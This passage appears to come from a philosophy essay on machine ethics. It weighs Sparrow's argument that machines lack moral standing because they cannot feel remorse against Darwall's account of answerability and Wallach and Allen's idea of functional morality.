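The claims about authority apply to machines that advise, and those about remorse apply to machines that decide. The argument against machine advice is strongest when someone defers to the machine as Adam does. Sparrow accepts that a machine can offer the kind of guidance a book does, such as a new way to frame a problem, and that the value of this guidance does not depend on who gives it. Much of what a reformer does is guidance of this kind. If a reader in 1958 had read in an anonymous pamphlet that his view of marriage rested on bad biology, he could have seen that this was right without knowing anything about the author's life, and a machine could have made the same point.

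A machine could not truthfully say, "I know what this law does to a family." Testimony like this often changes minds, but it has to come from someone who has lived through what they describe. A machine could pass on that person's testimony, as long as it did not present the experience as its own.

The argument is more persuasive about taking part in making norms. Stephen Darwall argues that people who make moral demands of one another assume the authority to do so and accept that they are answerable in return. If Sparrow is right about remorse, nobody can hold a machine answerable in this sense, so it has no standing to demand anything. Sparrow's view of remorse rests partly on the claim that people recognise emotions in faces and bodies, and would have no way to tell real remorse from false in a machine. This is the most disputable part of the argument, because people sometimes accept a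 written apology from someone they have never met, although they do assume that the writer has a life in which the wrong could matter.

Others think a machine can have useful moral competence without being a full moral agent. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen call this functional morality, the ability to detect morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them well. When a diabetic customer needs sugar, whether the robot at the counter notices and lets her go first matters much more than whether it could feel remorse if it didn't. Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect, and that designers can build machines that are better or worse at achieving set goals. To that extent, the disagreement is about whether to call such a machine ethical.

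Sparrow and defenders of functional morality still disagree about cases in which nobody has set the right goal. The defenders hope that a competent system will often handle these well too. Sparrow replies that designers and users are responsible for what the machine does even in cases they cannot foresee, and that this may be a strong reason not to use it when enough is at stake.

The distinction between advising and making norms is also less clear in practice than in Sparrow's argument, because a system with no authority can still have influence. If a popular assistant in 1958 had told couples that most people considered their marriages wrong, it would have been accurate and demanded nothing of them, but it would still have helped keep the norm in place. On Sparrow's view, the people who built it or chose to use it would have had to answer for that.
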